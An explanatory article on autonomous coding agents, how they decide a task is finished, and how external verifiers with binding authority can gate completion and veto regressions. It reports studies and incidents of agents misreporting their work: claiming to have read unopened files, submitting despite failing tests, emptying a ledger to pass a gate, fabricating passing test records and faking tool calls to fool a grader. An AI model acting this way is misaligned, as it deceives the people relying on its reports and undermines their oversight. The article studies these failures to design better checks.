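# Halt authority for autonomous agents: external verifiers that decide completion and block regressions

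## Agent loops and the decision that a task is finished

An autonomous agent is a language model that works on a task through software that lets it take actions such as reading files, editing them and running commands. An agent may take thousands of steps with nobody watching, so something has to decide when it stops and whether its work counts as done. In the simplest agents, the model makes both decisions. The alternative is to give them to a separate check that the agent cannot control, and that also blocks any change that breaks what already worked. Most of the experience so far comes from programming, where people have let agents run unattended for the longest.

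### The loop and its stopping rule

*How to build a coding agent* (Huntley, 2025), a workshop by one of the engineers behind the coding agent Amp, describes such an agent as 300 lines of code running in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run for the model. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Huntley's agent needs only five tools, which read files, list files, run commands, edit files and search the code. When he asked it for a short counting script, it wrote the file with one tool call, ran the script with another, and then reported in plain words that the script worked.

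According to *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, each pass through the loop makes exactly one model call, and the model receives the full conversation so far. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the loop, supplies tools and context, and enforces limits. In *Building Agents That Build Themselves*, hugobowne describes the harness as everything except the "brain".

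Stripped down, an agent loop looks like this:

```
conversation = [instructions, task]
loop:
    reply = call_model(conversation)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call:      # the stopping rule
        return reply                     # usually some form of "done"
    for each tool_call in reply:
        result = run(tool_call)
        add result to conversation
```

The stopping rule, on the fifth line, tests only whether the model asked for another tool, not whether the work is done. *Claude Agent SDK Agent Loop*, rickhigh's guide to Anthropic's kit for building agents, calls this "the entire stopping condition". *Agent Loop*, the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, describes the end of a model's turn as "the normal successful termination", but the turn may end without success. A model may stop calling tools because the work is complete, because it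 misread the task, or because it is asking the user a question, and the harness treats all three cases alike.

### A migration that goes wrong

Suppose an online shop takes card payments through a library, and the library has a new API (the set of functions it offers to other programs). The old payment function takes amounts in euros, and the new one takes them in cents. The shop's code calls the old function in forty places. A developer asks an agent to migrate the billing module to the new API and goes home.

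The agent changes thirty-eight of the calls, runs the billing module's tests, which pass, and replies that the migration is done. The other two calls are in an admin tool with its own build, which the agent never ran, and that tool no longer compiles. The agent also changed a shared function so that it returns order totals in cents. The monthly invoice uses the same function, so a customer who spent €40 now gets an invoice for €4,000.

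VentureBeat's report on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens with a migration that appeared successful although several pieces had never compiled, a failure that took days to catch. Tabularis' *code generation was only the beginning software development is becoming a loop* describes using an agent to move a desktop application to the web, which involved 366 call sites and more than a hundred files and took a little under 25 hours from the first commit to the last. Few people would reread that much code after a confident closing message.

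The agent that did the migration is the worker, and its closing message is a self-report, the worker's own statement that all or part of the task is finished. A verifier is whatever judges the work, whether a program, another model or the developer the next morning. A gate is a point in the loop that the work cannot pass without a verifier's approval. A completion condition is the statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. The shop had no gate and only a vague completion condition, since "migrate the billing module" doesn't specify whether the admin tool is included.

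A compiler would have caught the two missed calls. It is a deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. The invoice is harder, because code that prints €4,000 compiles perfectly well. Catching it takes an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare against, and here the old version of the shop would serve, since it still prints €40 for the same order. (Amp has a feature named the Oracle, but that is a second language model which the worker can consult. It has no special claim to be right.)

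The missed calls are unfinished work. The invoice is a regression, meaning something that used to work and no longer does. A verifier that only checked the items in the request would miss it, because the request didn't mention invoices. A verifier therefore needs two separate powers. It decides completion by comparing the work with the completion condition. It vetoes regressions by comparing the work with what existed before, and refuses a harmful change whatever else the change achieves. Neither check is enough alone, because an agent that did nothing would break nothing, and an agent that migrated all forty calls but broke the invoice would still meet the request as the developer wrote it.

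One could include the veto in the completion condition by adding "and everything that worked before still works". Anthropic's documentation, as VentureBeat reports it, similarly recommends naming what must not change along the way, such as the other test files. This is good advice, but if the check runs only at the end, the worker may already have built thirty more changes on top of the altered function, and somebody has to work out which one caused the problem. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) lists both faults among the habits of ordinary agents: the model declares a task complete when it isn't, and it reintroduces a bug that it fixed nine turns earlier. A check that ran only when the bug was fixed would miss its return.

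With both powers in place the loop changes shape:

```
conversation = [instructions, task]
loop until the budget runs out:
    reply = call_model(conversation)
    add reply to conversation
    for each tool_call in reply:
        result = run(tool_call)
        if tool_call commits a change and something that worked is now broken:
            undo the commit              # regression veto
            result = what broke
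        add result to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call:      # the self-report
        if the completion condition holds:
            return "success"             # completion decision
        add what is missing to conversation
return "stopped, not done"
```

The veto applies at the commit, when the worker saves a batch of changes. A veto on every edit would be unworkable because an edit such as renaming a function breaks its callers until the next edit repairs them. In this version, the harness still uses the worker's self-report to choose a sensible time to check.

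### A stopped run and a finished task

The last line of the new loop returns a result that the simple loop cannot express. A stopped run will make no further model calls, but that does not mean the task is done. A crash, an exhausted budget or a mistaken self-report can each stop a run before the work is finished.

An agent can also keep running after the work is good enough. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) passes on Huntley's word for this, "overbaking": if an agent loops for too long, the project gains oddities such as post-quantum cryptography support. Dex also describes a run of his own in which neither the agent's report that it was done nor his team's later judgement of the work settled whether the code would be merged. He and a colleague spent about an hour writing coding standards for a messy web interface, and he then left an agent to bring the code into line with them.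 Six hours later it "claimed to be finished", so he stopped it and sent the result to his team, who mostly liked it. The change then ran into conflicts with other people's work and was never merged.

Halt authority is the power to end a run and to record whether it succeeded. A harness can separate these two powers. For example, a spending cap should be able to end a run but not to record it as a success.

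### From code review to unattended loops

Software teams had an answer to this problem before agents existed. On many teams, people don't approve their own changes. A colleague reads each change, and a server runs automated tests before anyone merges it into the shared code. The volume of machine-written code has made it harder for people to read every change. Chris Parsons, in a guide that Fowler quotes, still holds that every change needs verifying before it ships, but notes that "verified" used to mean "read by you".

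Tests have also moved into the agent loop. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, a tutorial, gives its agent a test-running tool as its first new capability, so the developer no longer has to run the tests after each round. A failing test on a merge server can block the change, but inside the loop the failure is one more result in the conversation, and the agent may fix, misread or ignore it.

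The practice of leaving agents alone for long stretches owes a good deal to a single line of shell script. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a post that Dex dates to July 2025, named the technique after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script starts a coding agent on a file of instructions, waits for it to exit, and starts a new one on the same file, forever. The inner loop ends when the model stops calling tools, and the outer loop starts it again regardless, so the agent's "done" ends only a single pass. Huntley restarts the agent because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and he finds that its output gets worse as that space fills. He allows one item of work per pass and keeps the plan and the specifications in files for the next pass to read.

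That line has no exit condition, so in practice Huntley decided when to stop. He watched the to-do list "like a hawk" and often threw it out. Some mornings he woke to code that did not compile, and had to choose between resetting everything and writing new prompts to rescue it. He insisted on having checks that can reject bad code, such as the compiler, tests and security scanners, which he called back pressure. But in the prompts he published, the worker runs the tests. One instruction tells it to test the unit of code it has just improved. In the shop, those are the billing tests, and they passed. Another tells it to repair unrelated tests that fail, which only helps if somebody runs them. The model also often wrote placeholder code that compiled but did very little, and early on it sometimes continued to do so after he forbade it in capital letters.

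In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley describes Cursed, the programming language the loop produced. It has Gen Z slang for keywords, a compiler that builds working programs for three operating systems, and a standard library that he admits is incomplete. The Ralph technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025, and Anthropic released an official plugin that December. Dex disliked the plugin. He thought the point of Ralph was to cut work into small pieces, each with a fresh start, rather than to run forever.

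Others have added a stopping condition to Ralph. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* sketches a version in which the worker takes small tasks from a list with acceptance criteria, and the script ends the loop when it finds the word COMPLETE inside a special tag in the worker's output. This keeps the script simple, but it returns the decision to the worker, because the evidence is a word that the worker printed.

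*The Coming Loop*, an essay from 2026, states the contrary principle that in an outer loop "the harness decides when work is finished". Its author is unhappy with this, reporting that loops have worked well for porting code and for performance experiments but badly for code the author cares about, and that the human is left carrying messages once one machine receives the "done" signal and another judges it. The essay also argues that the harness's signal need not be objective, only useful enough to drive another iteration. That seems right for the decision to continue but wrong for the decision to stop, because a poor signal that causes another iteration wastes some money, while one that ends the run sends out the €4,000 invoice.

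Then the large developers built the outer loop into their products. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. It runs until Codex itself judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. Claude Code's equivalent followed in May and has a second model judge whether the goal is complete. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two labs had reached entirely different conclusions about who decides that a task is done.

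In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) writes that by August he could largely rely on the built-in commands instead of the home-made loops that he and others had been trying earlier in the year, mostly on personal projects where failure did little harm. He still does not let the agent that did the work decide whether the work is good. To explain why, he describes asking an agent to study competing products and draft changes that would close the gaps. He read its research, skimmed the code and almost pushed some of the changes. When he looked more carefully, he found that they would have made the product much more complicated for his users with little benefit, a fault that a compiler or test suite would not report.

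## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the most widely used agent frameworks mark a step complete and start the next one when the agent that did the work says it is finished. How much harm this does depends on how often the agent is wrong. Several research groups measured this in 2026, and their figures range from under a tenth of coding requests to more than half of long file reviews. The figures vary because the studies used different tasks and defined a false report differently.

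### Claims that the transcript contradicts

The most direct test of a self-report is to compare it with the record of what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built the OverclaimBench benchmark to do this (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave agents five review jobs, including auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the jobs were feasible, and the files for each fitted in every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line agents, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, with 20 runs for each model and job. One model refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

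The researchers then went through the tool calls and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helper agents. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). A separate model sorted the final reports from those runs. In 409 the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the silences misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. The explicit false claims alone make up 36% of all runs.

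The jobs also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that more review was needed. The misses came mainly from what agents had not read, not from the false claims themselves. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had seen in full, and 1.8% of the others.

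Sharing the reading among several agents is one possible remedy. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade such helpers. Requiring them produced more complete reviews but did not make the incomplete ones less misleading. With helpers, between 83% and 100% of incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates describe long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tuned the jobs mainly against one family of models. Agents seem to over-claim less often on short coding tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents across more than 500 steps and found 13 confirmed over-claims.

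### Checks that pass wrong work

An agent can also truthfully describe what it did, including the tests it ran, and still be wrong that its work is correct. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each run, language-model judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the task's official tests to learn whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

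The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they found. Just 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right.

That last figure is low because many of the first solutions were wrong. The checks passed about 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 first solutions are right, 27 of those pass, but so do 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only half of the passing solutions are right. If 90 of the 100 are right, the same checks pass 81 right solutions and only 4 wrong ones. An agent's report that its tests pass is therefore less reliable on hard tasks, even though it is needed more there.

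The 51.5% figure describes the agents' first complete solutions. As they kept working, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points by the end of the run. Self-checking is clearly useful while an agent is working, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding that the work is finished.

### How one missed mistake spreads

If the shop's developer doesn't notice the invoice problem, the agent that handles the next request will start from faulty code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens in that situation. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, consists of 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade the code after every request, but the agent never learns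 the result, and the chain continues whether or not the code passes.

On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests given singly and 51% of 20-request chains. A chain counts as complete only if the code after the last request passes every hidden test for the whole chain, so an agent that gets nineteen requests right but never fixes the other one fails the chain.

Much of the drop therefore comes from compounding a small failure rate over twenty requests. An agent with a 95% chance on each request, whose mistakes had no effect on later ones, would complete all twenty without a failure about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). The reported 51% is higher because it is based only on the final code, so mistakes that the agent repaired along the way don't lower it. When Cuadron and Gupta also required every request to pass at its own step, with nothing broken in between, the figure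 fell to just under 40%.

A separate experiment, not the headline comparison, establishes that mistakes spread. The researchers took cases in which an agent had submitted wrong work as complete, gave it the next request, and counted only failures of the new request's own tests. They compared these results with the same agent's results after work that had passed, and with its results on the same new requests when it was given the original developers' code.

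| Model | Next request fails after verified work | Same requests as in the last column, on the developers' code | Next request fails after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The middle column accounts for the possibility that requests after a mistake may be harder. Harder requests explain about half of the rise for Fable 5 and a little over a third of it for GPT-6 Astra. The broken code accounts for the rest, a difference of 9 to 19 points across the three models, although the smallest difference, for Fable 5, could be chance. When the agent had repaired its mistake before moving on, the next request failed only 3% to 6% of the time, though the mistakes that agents can repair may be milder. Poor code quality in general does not seem to be the problem, since agents did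 nearly as well on their own verified code as on code written by people.

One chain, from a Python project called cleo, shows how this goes wrong. The agent, running GPT-5.6, first had to add three decorators, which are short labels placed above a function, here to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work alone. The agent did this correctly. Its next task was to let the decorators stack on one function. In a new conversation, it looked for older behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was nothing to protect. It rewrote them so that those two no longer worked alone. The agent's own tests and the hidden test for the new request passed, but two tests from the earlier request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

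In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke. A verifier without a regression veto would have accepted all of that work. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later in the chain.

Cuadron and Gupta then tried a minimal outside check. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no details, and got one round to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. A fresh conversation on the same code without the message did not help, so the information mattered more than the new start. The repair rounds also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, because agents that didn't know what had failed broke other things. In tests with two of the models, naming the failing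 tests once helped about as much as three rounds of bare rejection.

The 59% comes from a verifier that no real team has, since it used hidden tests for every request. The benchmark may also slightly overstate how often agents fail. Models that examined 4,787 failures attributed about one in six to a hidden test that was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start.

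### Stopping too early and never stopping

Coding agents nearly always announce that they have finished, so it is easy to overlook the opposite error of failing to report finished work. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as robots in simulated houses, on tasks such as finding an object, switching on a lamp or moving things from place to place. The agent saw only its own camera view and got no signal that an action had worked. To end an episode properly, it had to submit a report on the state of the task. The researchers scored separately whether the house was in the right state at the end and whether the agent had also reported it correctly.

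Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it kept going, mostly walking around, until it ran out of steps.

Other models made the opposite error and reported unfinished tasks as finished. Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, did this in 69.9% of episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when something had blocked their path or was out of reach. This feedback did not teach Claude Sonnet 4 to recognise when a task was finished. It made far fewer false reports, but it more often failed to report at all, and its score on the measure that requires a correct report rose by less than one point.

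The gap between models also appears in newer robot tests. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot by writing code, GPT-6 Astra ended its attempts by correctly judging success or failure more often than Claude Opus 5 did, including on failed attempts.

A loop needs different powers to handle the two errors. A gate that only rejects premature reports would not have helped InternVL, which needed an external check to detect that the lamp was already on and end the run.

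### Why agents report too soon

Narrow tests are the best-documented cause of these false reports. The shop's agent ran the billing tests, which didn't cover invoices or the admin tool. The agents on BOBA-Bench also ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but passing them made little difference. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that writes its own tests tends to test what it built, which may differ from what the user asked for.

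The tests were not always at fault, though. In a sample of 300 missed mistakes from earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta found at least 43, about one in seven, in which the agent submitted its work despite seeing a relevant test fail. In each, the agent's own output named a test that the hidden grader also failed, and its last mention of that test still showed a failure.

A related cause is that an agent can repeat a mistake when it checks its work. If it misreads a request, it will write the wrong code and then a test that agrees with it. The researchers also tested whether models could judge finished implementations without being told who had written them. Half of the implementations were wrong, and the ten models judged correctly 53% of the time, even though they could run the code and write tests. Some accepted almost everything, others rejected about half of the correct work, and several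 were more lenient with their own code. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the failures had been unrelated. Some requests are hard or badly written, so this overlap is not purely evidence that models share the same weaknesses, but it does suggest that a second model may fail where the first one did.

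Agents may also rush their work as their context window fills up. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit, rather than using the space it had left. This habit became known as "context anxiety". The usual technique for long runs is compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic found that this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, and that the harness had to start a clean conversation with a handover note instead. Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin around the same model, wrote in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that its assumptions about how to design an agent no longer held.

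Context anxiety probably explains little of the newer results. BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation for every request. The files in OverclaimBench fit in every model's context window, so a real lack of space can't explain why some went unread, although models might have skipped them because they wrongly judged that space was short.

The remaining explanation is that developers train agents partly by rewarding attempts that a grader scores as successful. If the grader sees mainly the final answer, a report that admits to skipping forty files may score worse than one that claims to have read them all, and training then teaches the model to make false claims. Smyth and colleagues describe a second way this can happen, which doesn't depend on the grader being fooled. If the training tasks are short enough that the model always does the work it reports, training doesn't distinguish doing the work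 from saying it is done. The model's reports become false only when the work is long and dull.

Both accounts are plausible, and OverclaimBench tested neither. The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped a task it could have done.

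### Error and deception

A false report is a lie only if the agent intends to mislead, and most of these measurements cannot show intent. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining overclaiming as a report that contradicts the agent's own transcript. In the cleo chain, the agent looked for old behaviour to protect and drew the wrong conclusion, which is a clear case of honest error. A claim to have read unopened files is harder to excuse, because the record of which files the agent had opened was in its context when it wrote the report. Even so, the model may have written the usual closing paragraph without consulting that record.

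In the robot study, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues note that an agent might have misjudged the scene or might have reported success as a default way to end the task, and that its behaviour looks the same in both cases.

Error is not a credible explanation in at least one case. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

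Whether the agent erred or cheated matters for the design of the verifier, though not to the customer with the €4,000 invoice. Running checks that the agent did not write may be enough to catch honest mistakes. If the agent fakes tool calls, the verifier also has to gather its evidence from a source the agent cannot alter, and a transcript the agent helped to produce may not qualify.

### What newer models do better

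Part of the problem is going away as models improve. On BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2% of chains. Opus 5, released in July, completed 61.6%, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 66.7%. Over the same four months, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked fell from 42.4% to 22.9%. Context anxiety has also faded enough that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the fix for it as an example of how a harness can encode assumptions that go stale as models improve.

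Training also improves self-checking. Luo and colleagues let small models work until they had a complete solution, then had a stronger model check and repair it. When the small models were trained on these checks and repairs, their success rates on TerminalBench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

Honesty about unfinished work has improved much less. On OverclaimBench, the more capable models in a family generally read all the files more often. Claude Fable 5 did so in 47% of runs and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 25%. But when models left files unread, the more capable ones were not clearly more likely to say so. Claude Opus 5 did best, and it still misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Models have also hardly improved at judging finished code. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten reviewers on BOBA-Bench, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations.

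When agents improve, users also tend to give them longer runs, which makes a failure somewhere in the run more likely. Opus 5.5 went through twenty requests without a failure in about 56% of attempts. If its error rate stayed the same, it would get through a hundred requests without a failure in about 6% of attempts.

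## What makes a verifier independent and its verdict binding

The shop's developer could add a checking step that runs after the migration and before anyone merges it. If the agent can edit that step, or if the step relies on the agent's summary of its own work, the check adds little to the agent's closing message. If the harness can continue after a failed check, the check is only advisory. A useful verifier has to be independent of the agent, and its verdict has to be binding on the harness.

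### Conditions for independence

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues define independence by three conditions: the worker and the gate are separate objects, the gate reads the work rather than the worker's account of it, and the worker cannot write to the gate's code or reference data. A developer can check all three before a run starts because they concern what each program may read and write, not how well it performs.

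To enforce the ban on writing, the author of the loop lists the files that the worker may not change. Everything else in the workspace belongs to the worker. For the shop, the list might look like this:

```
protected:
  checks/**                      # the programs that judge the work
  reference/old_invoices.json    # what the old shop printed
  test_settings.toml             # which tests the test runner collects
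```

The settings file is protected because an agent could, by editing it, leave every test intact and still drop the failing ones from the test run. After each attempt, the harness checks the protected files for changes and ends the run if it finds any.

The developer has to choose carefully what to protect from the worker's edits. Billing tests that call the old payment function have to change during the migration, so the worker must be able to edit them, and the developer can't rely on them alone. The old invoices should stay the same however the payment code changes, so the developer can protect them.

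Many teams already run a validation step after the work step in the same repository, but Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that this meets only the first condition. An agent that changes the invoice code can change the expected total in the invoice test in the same commit, and the two will then agree on €4,000. It may do so in good faith, since programmers routinely update tests to match new behaviour. The validation step also often receives the worker's transcript or a summary of it, so a persuasive description can influence the verdict. The shop can fix this within one repository by using a harness that withholds the transcript from the gate and the protected files from the worker.

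DeepSeek's open-source agent harness, published in August 2026, restricts who may report completion but does not check the work. It accepts a completion report only if the report comes with human input or belongs to the current round of work, which stops an outdated process from closing the job. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that DeepSeek describes completion as "worker self-declaration" in its documentation and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

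A check that runs from protected code can still get its answer from the thing it is checking, a fault that Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation. Their system required a written reason with every passing verdict. It checked whether the reason was blank by calling the reason's own text-trimming function, so a gate could supply an empty reason with a doctored function that returned "looks-fine". The repaired check uses the programming language's own trimming function. In another case, they tested an installer against a stand-in that accepted every installation, so the test passed even though several common systems refused the same installation.

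Independence also restricts the verifier. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents may propose that a task is complete, but a separate verifier decides whether to admit the claim. The verifier has read-only access, so it can't repair the work and then approve its own repairs. It refuses the claim if the evidence is weak, a check was skipped or an owner is missing, a policy engineers call failing closed.

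### Pass, reject and unable to judge

Suppose the invoice comparison stops because it can't read a file. If the file holds the new shop's invoices, the agent produced it badly and should try again. If it is the protected file of old invoices, another attempt can't help because the agent isn't allowed to change that file, so the run should stop for somebody to repair the check. The error message may be the same in both cases.

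Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give a gate three possible verdicts, and use the list of protected files to tell a fault in the work from a fault in the check. In the shop they would work like this:

| What the gate finds | Verdict | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| The new invoices match the old ones | Pass | Records the step as done |
| An invoice shows €4,000 instead of €40 | Reject | Returns the finding to the agent |
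| The new invoices are missing, empty or unreadable | Reject | Returns the finding to the agent |
| The protected old invoices are missing or unreadable | Unable to judge | Stops and reports a broken check |

In the third row, the missing invoice file is a finding about the work, because the agent was supposed to produce it. It is easy to mistake for an inability to judge, since the gate has nothing to compare. Twenty-four checkers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' own collection made this mistake. When a worker produced a malformed data file, the run ended, although the gate could have reported what to fix. The mistake also made the gates look better in testing, because 84 of 233 deliberately altered samples were recorded as "not judged" and excluded from the results.

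A gate that passes an empty artifact does more damage. In one of their loops, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so deleting every transaction was the quickest way to pass. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

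Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate vacuous, a term from formal verification, and found 47 of them in code that had already passed review. A reviewer who reads line by line may miss the fault because each condition is a correct requirement. For example, "Every transaction has a category" is also true when there are no transactions.

Sometimes a gate finds nothing to check because of how it searches. Another of their gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a reference file of known law reports, then looked up each match in the same file. A made-up case in a series missing from the file never matched the pattern, so the gate found no citations to check and passed the document.

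The remedy is to check that the work exists, and where possible that there is the right amount of it, before checking its properties. The repaired accounts gate stores the identifiers of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing. The shop's gate should likewise require an invoice for every old order. A minimum set too high would reject legitimate work, so the developer needs to know how many invoices there should be.

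### What a recorded "done" proves

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no step in their system can end as done without a passing verdict from its gate. Slightly simplified, the loop for one step is:

```
repeat up to the attempt limit:
    run the worker
    if a protected file changed:      return "killed"
    verdict = gate(files)             # never sees the transcript
    write the verdict to the log
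    if verdict is "pass":             return "done"
    if verdict is "unable to judge":  return "error"
return "stopped, not done"
```

The proof follows from the loop's code. Only one line returns "done", and the loop reaches it only when the verdict is a pass. The gate issues that verdict without receiving the worker's transcript, and the harness writes the verdict to the log before the loop returns "done". No line of the loop uses what the worker says, so the proof assumes nothing about the worker's honesty or skill. A job with several steps is done only when every step is done, so its log must contain a pass for each one. To test the real program, the researchers pair a worker that always claims success with a gate that always refuses, and check that the run never ends as done.

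Someone who wasn't present can check the result by reading the log, provided nobody has altered it. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so changing an entry in the middle leaves a hash that no longer matches. But no later entry protects the last one, which holds the final verdict, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash. The team therefore has to store the last entry's hash somewhere the run can't reach, such as the log of a separate build server.

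The proof guarantees that a verdict exists, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the shop's gate checks only that there is one invoice per order, the €4,000 invoice passes, and the customer is overcharged even though the record of the run is sound. The proof does make the result depend on the gate alone, and a team can test a gate against known faults before relying on it.

### Evidence tied to the exact code

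A verdict can be correct but apply to an outdated version of the code. Suppose the invoice comparison passes at 3:00, and at 3:10 the agent changes the shared function that calculates order totals. The log still shows a pass, but that pass only covers the code as it was before the change.

Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, treat "reviewed", "tested" and "done" as claims that take effect only when fresh evidence supports them. The evidence must be tied to the current state of the source files and checkable by a program. By "proof" they mean evidence that the gate will accept, not a mathematical demonstration that the code is correct.

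A harness can tie a test result to the code that was tested by computing a fingerprint of the files when it runs the tests and again when the work reaches the gate. If the fingerprints differ, the old result no longer counts. In the shop example, the change at 3:10 would force another invoice comparison.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) applies the same rule to reviews and reports. Its system fingerprints the complete change, each piece of evidence and the final report separately, and records the task and code version they belong to. If a reviewer approves a file and the worker then replaces it with a different file of the same name, the approval does not carry over. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a production deployment in which a workflow stopped when its approval and test results had become stale, instead of reusing them. This single recorded case shows that the mechanism can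 work, but not how reliably it does.

Small errors can defeat the rule. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that required agents to obtain a permit before sending code to a shared repository. Its script checked the files in the agent's working folder instead of the code the agent was sending. The two can differ, for instance when an agent has corrected a file but hasn't committed the correction. Some changes passed the local check and then failed on the server.

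An agent can also fabricate evidence. During the development of the system in *Nidus* (2026), an agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. Matching fingerprints would not have exposed this, because an agent can attach a correct fingerprint to a false result. The developers then made running the tests the only way to submit evidence. The ban on writing to the gate's files must cover its results too, so that the worker can start a test but cannot write the outcome.

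### Advice and authority

A reviewer can be independent, well informed and correct but lack the power to stop an agent. Advice alone may not be enough, since agents on BOBA-Bench sometimes submitted work despite seeing a relevant test fail.

The most direct evidence on whether authority matters comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They compared ways of controlling the loop in 9,240 trials on 24 tasks, using one family of models. They measured bad work that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. The main comparison used 1,800 trials per arm, each with a problem injected by the researchers.

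| Arm | Control over the work | Bad work that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Naive loop | A computing budget, with no enforced review | 31 of 1,800 (1.7%) |
| Advisory review | A reviewer whose findings do not block the work | 14 of 1,800 (0.8%) |
| Gated loop | Work cannot move on until it passes review | 2 of 1,800 (0.1%) |

Huang and colleagues preregistered a comparison between the naive loop and the gated loop. The gated loop did better by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.5. But the gated loop both adds a reviewer and makes the review binding, so comparing it with advisory review is more informative about authority. That comparison also makes extra computing an unlikely explanation, because the Proof-or-Stop project page reports that the two arms used nearly the same number of tokens, the units of text that models process.

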